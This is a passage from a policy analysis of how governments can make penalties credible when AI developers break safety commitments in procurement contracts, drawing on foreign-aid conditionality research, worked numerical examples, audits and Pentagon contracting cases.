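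The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the White House Accord.

These scores reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish their actions, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. A company that scored zero could have had no protection, or excellent protection that it did not disclose. A high score does not show that the commitments worked, since some companies would have done the same things without them.

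A government relying on public evidence could therefore punish a careful but secretive company and spare a careless one that published a lot. It could avoid this by writing contracts that require companies to provide proof confidentially. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor them. The Accord improves on this with deadlines and outside auditors, but leaves open how much the public, or the agencies that buy the models, will learn from the audits.

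### When the developer changes its promise

A developer can also lawfully weaken a commitment instead of breaking it. In February 2026, seven months into its agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a narrower one. If the agreement had simply referred to Anthropic's safety policy, the Pentagon would have been paying for a weaker promise from then on.

The government can see when the policy changes, since Anthropic has to publish each new version. The difficulty is deciding whether a change is bad enough to act on. Some changes are improvements, or at least reasonable, such as the longer interval between evaluations. A contract tied to the first version of the policy would have kept the promise to pause, but also the rushed three-month timetable.

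The Pentagon does not appear to have objected to the weaker promise. That same month, it threatened to exclude Anthropic because the company kept two usage restrictions. If officials had cared about the promise to pause, they could have raised it in their talks with the company.

Punishing a developer for revising a promise could also backfire. Anthropic's original promise was voluntary, and other developers could avoid punishment by promising less or using vaguer words, especially if they expected to revise their policies during a long contract. OpenAI's agreement with the GSA runs for 27 months, and the promise that Anthropic dropped had lasted about 29.

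## Ways to make a cut-off believable

In the example of the ministry with no good replacement, cancelling leaves the ministry 20 worse off than carrying on. Carrying on with a developer in breach is worth 100 (v). Cancelling is worth 80, with 70 from the replacement (w) and 10 from better behaviour by other suppliers (D). A remedy can raise w or D, lower v, or give the ministry a penalty it can impose without cancelling. It can also make the ministry more likely to find out about a breach.

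### Paying for what the recipient has already done

A donor that pays for promised reforms may later have to punish a government it wants to help. It can avoid this by choosing recipients on their past conduct, which aid economists call selectivity. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid* (2025) gives the usual reason, that the same money does more for growth in countries with good policies. Selectivity also makes a threat to withhold aid more credible, because the donor decides before projects begin, when refusing doesn't mean abandoning half-finished work.

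Clist, Isopi and Morrissey report in *Selectivity on Aid Modality* that the World Bank and several other donors accepted the idea of selectivity, but that there is little evidence they gave more to countries with better policies. Svensson points out that few poor countries have the institutions to qualify. He also cites a World Bank finding that governments asked to write poverty reduction plans concentrated on completing the documents that gave them access to money. A ministry that chose AI developers by their published safety policies might similarly get well-written policies without safer practices. It would also have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from.

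A funder can also pay on results, for example by releasing a fee each time a developer completes an agreed test. If the developer breaks its promise, the funder still holds the money and has nothing to recover.

The best evidence for rewarding results comes from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency that gives aid to countries with good records. In *Does conditionality work*, Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012) tested whether the prospect of this aid led governments to control corruption better. They found a strong effect immediately after the United States announced the scheme, but it seems to have weakened as governments became less sure when the aid would come and how much they would get.

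Late rewards raise the assurance problem again. A government that cleans up its customs service and then waits years for its reward has little reason to continue. A developer could face a similar delay, because the ministry has what it wanted once the tests are finished and may be slow to pay. A fixed fee and a payment date in the contract would reduce this risk.

### Making recipients share a budget

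Withholding money is easier if the funder has another good use for it. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposed that donors commit a total sum to a group of countries and divide it later according to how much each had reformed. Paying a government that had broken its promises would then take money from one that had kept them, which raises w, the value of stopping.

The comparison also helps the donor judge excuses. If a drought damages every country's budget and they all miss their targets, none of them falls behind the others. A government that misses its target while its neighbours meet theirs has a weaker excuse.

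The Pentagon could have pooled the $200 million ceilings in its 2025 agreements with four AI developers and divided the $800 million partly by how well each kept its safety commitments. If the developer with the best record had received $300 million and the one with the worst $100 million, the Pentagon would have put a large sum at stake without dropping any developer.

Svensson assumes that recipients do not collude, but four companies can coordinate more easily than dozens of governments. Even without talking to each other, all four might skip the same expensive test and none would lose its share, so the funder would need a minimum standard as well as a ranking. Competition also makes each recipient's income less predictable, though a donor can limit this by having recipients compete for only part of the budget. Svensson expects some resistance inside aid agencies, because managers would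 lose discretion and have to make harder choices.

The scheme works only if the funder is willing to move the money. A donor that cares most about the poorest country may keep funding it whatever its government does. A ministry that needs one particular model cannot get the same work from another developer, even by paying more.

### Giving the decision to someone else

If sympathy for the recipient makes a threat hard to believe, a funder can let a less sympathetic body decide whether to cut off the money. FREE Policy Briefs' *Strategic Aid Financing* describes Svensson's 2000 argument that the poor can gain when a donor hands part of its budget to an agency that is less concerned about poverty, because governments expect this agency to refuse them aid and so they reform.

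The same could apply to a government that regards an AI developer as a national asset. Its sympathy lowers w, and in the earlier example a lower w was enough to make the threat empty even with a second supplier ready. A body without that sympathy would carry out the cut-off.

FREE Policy Briefs doubts that international agencies are less sympathetic, since donor governments set their aims. It prefers Simon and Valasek's (2016) bargaining explanation. Suppose one donor favours country A, another favours country B, and they must agree how to divide a joint fund. Each donor can argue more successfully for its favoured country if that country has reformed. Both countries therefore have a reason to reform, even if neither donor could enforce a condition alone. Pooling works best when donors share goals but prefer different recipients.

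Delegating aid to multilateral agencies has had mixed results. Candel-Sánchez (2021), in *On foreign aid effectiveness*, cites a study covering 1970 to 2001 which found that aid through these agencies was more effective than aid from individual governments. He also cites evidence that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank favoured politically important countries. Some donors rely on these bodies' judgment without giving them the money. Norway, for example, made its aid to Tanzania conditional on Tanzania reaching agreements with the IMF and the World Bank.

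A body that does not use the model should decide whether to cut off an AI supplier, just as the agency that suspended BP did not need its fuel. If the agencies that use the model can overrule that body, it will be least effective with the suppliers they need most, but without that check it may cut off a supplier too readily, because the disruption would fall on other agencies.

### Penalising the funder that pays anyway

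In *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014), the donor still decides whether to give aid but faces a penalty for giving it to a government that has not reformed. The penalty lowers v, the value of carrying on.

In his numerical example, a donor that cannot commit gives 8.3 units of aid to a government that carries out about 15 per cent of the reform. If the donor could commit, it would give 4.9 units and the government would complete the reform. Without commitment, the donor spends 70 per cent more, yet people in the recipient country have about 2 per cent less to live on.

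Under Candel-Sánchez's scheme, the donor would owe a penalty of about 2.5 for every unit of aid it gave to a government that had done little or nothing. If the government still did only 15 per cent of the reform, the donor would cut its aid from 8.3 to about 7.3. That loss is big enough to make the government prefer full reform, in which case the donor owes nothing. The donor may not know how costly the reform is for the government, so the government states the cost and the donor chooses how severe its own penalty will be. Candel-Sánchez proves that the government then does best by telling the truth.

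If the ministry faced a budget cut of 25 for paying after a confirmed breach, v would fall from 100 to 75. Stopping is worth 80, so the ministry would stop.

Somebody has to collect the penalty. Candel-Sánchez suggests using a treaty between donors, an international agency, or a bond that the donor gets back only if the recipient meets the conditions. A ministry would probably answer to the finance ministry or the legislature, and either might waive the penalty if the AI model was important enough. Candel-Sánchez also warns that officials who both set the conditions and make the payments would respond to the penalty by setting easier conditions. They would also have less reason to look for breaches.

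This scheme has only theoretical support. A milder version would be easier to try. Candel-Sánchez recommends making it simple to move withheld money to another use, and ensuring that neither the department nor the official in charge suffers for withholding it. This would reduce the pressure to spend that kept aid flowing to governments that broke their promises.

### Keeping a second supplier ready

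A qualified second supplier raises w directly. In the clearest real case, the US Air Force was able to punish Boeing because Lockheed could take over some of the launches.

A second supplier is useful only if it can take over quickly, so the ministry has to give it real work. Suppose this costs 6 a year in duplicated licences and training. If the threat of switching secures compliance worth 12 a year, the ministry gains overall. But if the compliance mostly benefits people outside the ministry, officials may cut the second supplier from the budget as waste.

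Portable data and exit plans, which the General Services Administration's new AI clause covers, also make switching easier, but an untested plan may not work. A ministry could run one office on a rival's model for a week each year, using exported data, and record what broke. This would show officials how difficult and expensive switching would be. A successful trial would also make the current developer take a threat to leave more seriously, though a failed one would weaken the threat if the developer heard about it.

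### Smaller penalties

Long before cancelling, a ministry could withhold a payment or decide not to renew. Candel-Sánchez argues that a gradual rule is more credible than withdrawing all aid, because a recipient that has done part of what it promised still gets some of the aid. But his model assumes that the donor follows a rule set by an aid agency, so it does not prove that a donor would stick to one. What the ministry itself stands to gain or lose is a better reason to expect it to act.

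Suppose the contract lets the ministry withhold 30 after a confirmed breach. The ministry keeps the model and saves 30, but loses 10 through legal disputes and less helpful service. Withholding the payment leaves it 20 better off, whereas cancelling would leave it 20 worse off. The penalty is therefore credible even if no other developer hears about it.

A threat not to renew can also be credible. The rival's model is worth 90, and switching mid-contract would cost 20. If the ministry waits for renewal, it can get the rival cleared while the old contract is still running, which reduces that cost to 5. If the rival also cuts its price by 10 to win the business, w rises to 95. Adding 10 for the effect on other suppliers makes leaving worth 105, compared with 100 for staying.

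Complying costs the developer 20, so its stake still has to exceed 20 divided by how much a breach raises its chance of being punished.

| Penalty | Ministry's gain from acting | How much a breach raises the chance of the penalty | Stake must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | −20 | 0 | No stake is enough |
| Withheld payment | +20 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Lost renewal | +5 | 0.5 | 40 |

The figure of 0.8 assumes that the ministry detects four breaches in five and acts on all of them. The figure of 0.5 allows for the chance that the developer would lose the renewal even without a breach. If a developer with a clean record has a 20 per cent chance of losing it and one in breach has a 70 per cent chance, the difference is 0.5.

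Withholding 30 is therefore enough to make the developer comply, but withholding 20 is not. Losing a renewal worth 50 is also enough if the renewal is close. If it is two years away and the developer counts a loss that far off at 70 per cent of a present one, the renewal has to be worth more than 57. Two penalties that are too small individually can be enough together. For example, withholding 15 and putting a renewal worth 20 at risk gives the developer a sufficient expected loss of 22.

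Actual government contracts may be too small for withheld payments to enforce expensive commitments. In the earlier example, finishing a model's tests cost Anthropic $108 million in delayed sales. If the chance of being caught skipping them were 0.8, the government would have to withhold more than $135 million to deter it, but Anthropic's Pentagon agreement allowed an average of only $100 million a year. Withholding payments of that size could still enforce cheaper commitments, such as commissioning an audit or reporting incidents on time. A $1 contract leaves almost nothing to withhold, so the developer would have to put down a deposit.

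A ministry that gains by withholding money also has a reason to claim breaches that did not happen. Developers that expect this will raise their prices or see less point in complying. The ministry could reduce the temptation by letting an outside auditor decide whether there was a breach and paying the withheld money into a separate fund for safety research. Giving up the withheld 30 would leave the ministry 10 worse off from the dispute. Its threat would then be credible only if it expected better compliance later to be worth more than 10.

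### Checks before the award, and auditors after it

A ministry can favour safer developers before it depends on any of them by checking safety before making an award and by giving safer developers a higher score. If officials also deduct points for confirmed breaches, a developer with a bad record is more likely to lose its renewal, which raises the 0.5 in the table. Both approaches depend on accurate information about the developer.

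Cybersecurity shows the risk of relying on suppliers' own claims of compliance. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes how the Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own security. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they had failed to apply many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 per cent claimed to comply on the basis of their own assessments, but only 13 per cent met the minimum requirements, so at least four in five of those claims were wrong.

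The Pentagon then proposed on-site checks of suppliers before any award. Suppliers and other agencies objected to the burden. After 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of vendors needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker reports estimated costs of about $37,000 a year for an outside assessment and certification, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment.

These costs were a serious problem mainly because so many companies, some of them small, had to pay them. A government could audit every frontier developer without that problem, although testing a frontier model properly would cost far more per company than checking a contractor's network. Schoemaker recommends saving audits for riskier systems. He criticises federal guidance from 2024 for applying the same minimum standards to an AI that controls a sorting arm on an assembly line as to one that guides a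 missile.

Auditors raise the chance of detecting a breach, which reduces the stake a funder needs. Suppose a ministry always acts on the breaches it catches. If it relies on a developer's own reports and catches one breach in five, the stake has to exceed 100. If an auditor helps it catch four in five, the stake only has to exceed 25.

Who decides what to do with an audit also matters. Frank Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, objected that the Pentagon's plan would let private auditors decide which companies could bid, which he considered the government's job. FedRAMP's audits of cloud services met less resistance. The auditors report to both the company and the government, and the government makes the final decision. Schoemaker recommends the same division for AI. This keeps officials accountable, but an agency that needs the product can still overlook a bad report.

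Agencies also need staff who understand the rules. The Pentagon made its security requirements mandatory for suppliers in 2017 but did not issue instructions and training requirements for its own employees until 2020. In 2023 its inspector general found that employees were still not completing the training consistently.

Incident reporting is another way to detect breaches. Pentagon contractors must report a compromise that affects their systems, the data on them or their ability to do the work. Schoemaker argues that the chance to win federal contracts has led more companies to adopt reporting, though he gives no figures for how many incidents go unreported. He notes that AI incidents also include harm from a model working as intended, so a contract has to define incidents more broadly.

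### Objections and replies

A second supplier may offer weaker safety terms. OpenAI became an alternative to Anthropic at the Pentagon partly because it accepted "any lawful use" as the general rule. If two developers know that a ministry can switch between them, they may compete by dropping precautions that slow delivery. The usual reply is that the ministry should set the same minimum safety condition for every bidder. That would stop developers from competing on the condition, but only if the ministry checks the replacement as carefully as the supplier it is leaving. Switching doesn't improve safety if both suppliers have skipped the same tests.

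Automatic penalties are easier to believe because no official has to choose to impose them, as when some of Hungary's frozen European Union money expired. But an automatic penalty can fall on the wrong party. If a ministry stops paying a prime contractor because the developer supplying the contractor's AI missed a test, the contractor may lose money while the developer loses almost nothing. If the ministry loses access to the model, its staff and the public may suffer.

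Better drafting can fix part of this. The contract can require the prime contractor to pass the deduction on to the developer, and it can give the developer a fixed period to finish a missed test before the penalty applies. It can also scale the penalty to the breach, so that completing an evaluation three days late costs the developer much less than never doing it. Each exception makes the penalty fairer but gives officials another way to avoid imposing it.

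A government can also use a more believable threat of cut-off against safety. Second suppliers, portable data and limits on exemptions make it easier for a government to leave a developer for any reason, including the developer's refusal to remove its safeguards. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 already combines a push for several suppliers with a threat against companies that restrict military use. A developer might reasonably fear that a penalty clause written to enforce testing would later be used to enforce a different demand.

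Some remedies carry less of this risk. If a payment depends on a published test, and an independent auditor decides whether the developer completed it, the government can't easily use the payment as leverage for other purposes, as it could with a general right to suspend or terminate. But even a narrow clause lasts only until the next contract, when a government that wants fewer safeguards can write different terms.

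### Fixing the duty in law

These weaknesses are the main reason to legislate. Congress could write the penalty into purchasing law, for instance by requiring every agency to withhold a fixed share of payments once an independent reviewer finds that a developer has broken a safety commitment. Officials under pressure to keep a supplier happy could not then waive the penalty. The law could also forbid all agencies from demanding that developers remove safeguards against catastrophic misuse, whereas a contract with one agency cannot bind the others.

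Congress could also regulate developers directly. A fine can be credible even if w is very low. A ministry's second supplier would have to meet the same standard as the first. The fine could be based on the harm a breach might cause or on the developer's total sales, which are far larger than most government contracts.

Contracts are still useful in the meantime because agencies can act without waiting for Congress. Schoemaker adds that companies often extend practices they adopt for government work to their commercial business. He reports that federal cybersecurity standards became a model for governments and industries worldwide. Legislators can also copy purchasing terms that have already been tested, as they did with FedRAMP.

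A law still needs someone willing to enforce it, as Nixon's handling of the threat to cut funding to segregated schools showed. Legislators can make it harder for a later government to stop enforcing the law by giving the regulator independent leadership and secure funding, and by letting courts order the regulator to act. But a waiver for suppliers that are hard to replace, like the one in the debarment rules, can weaken the law.
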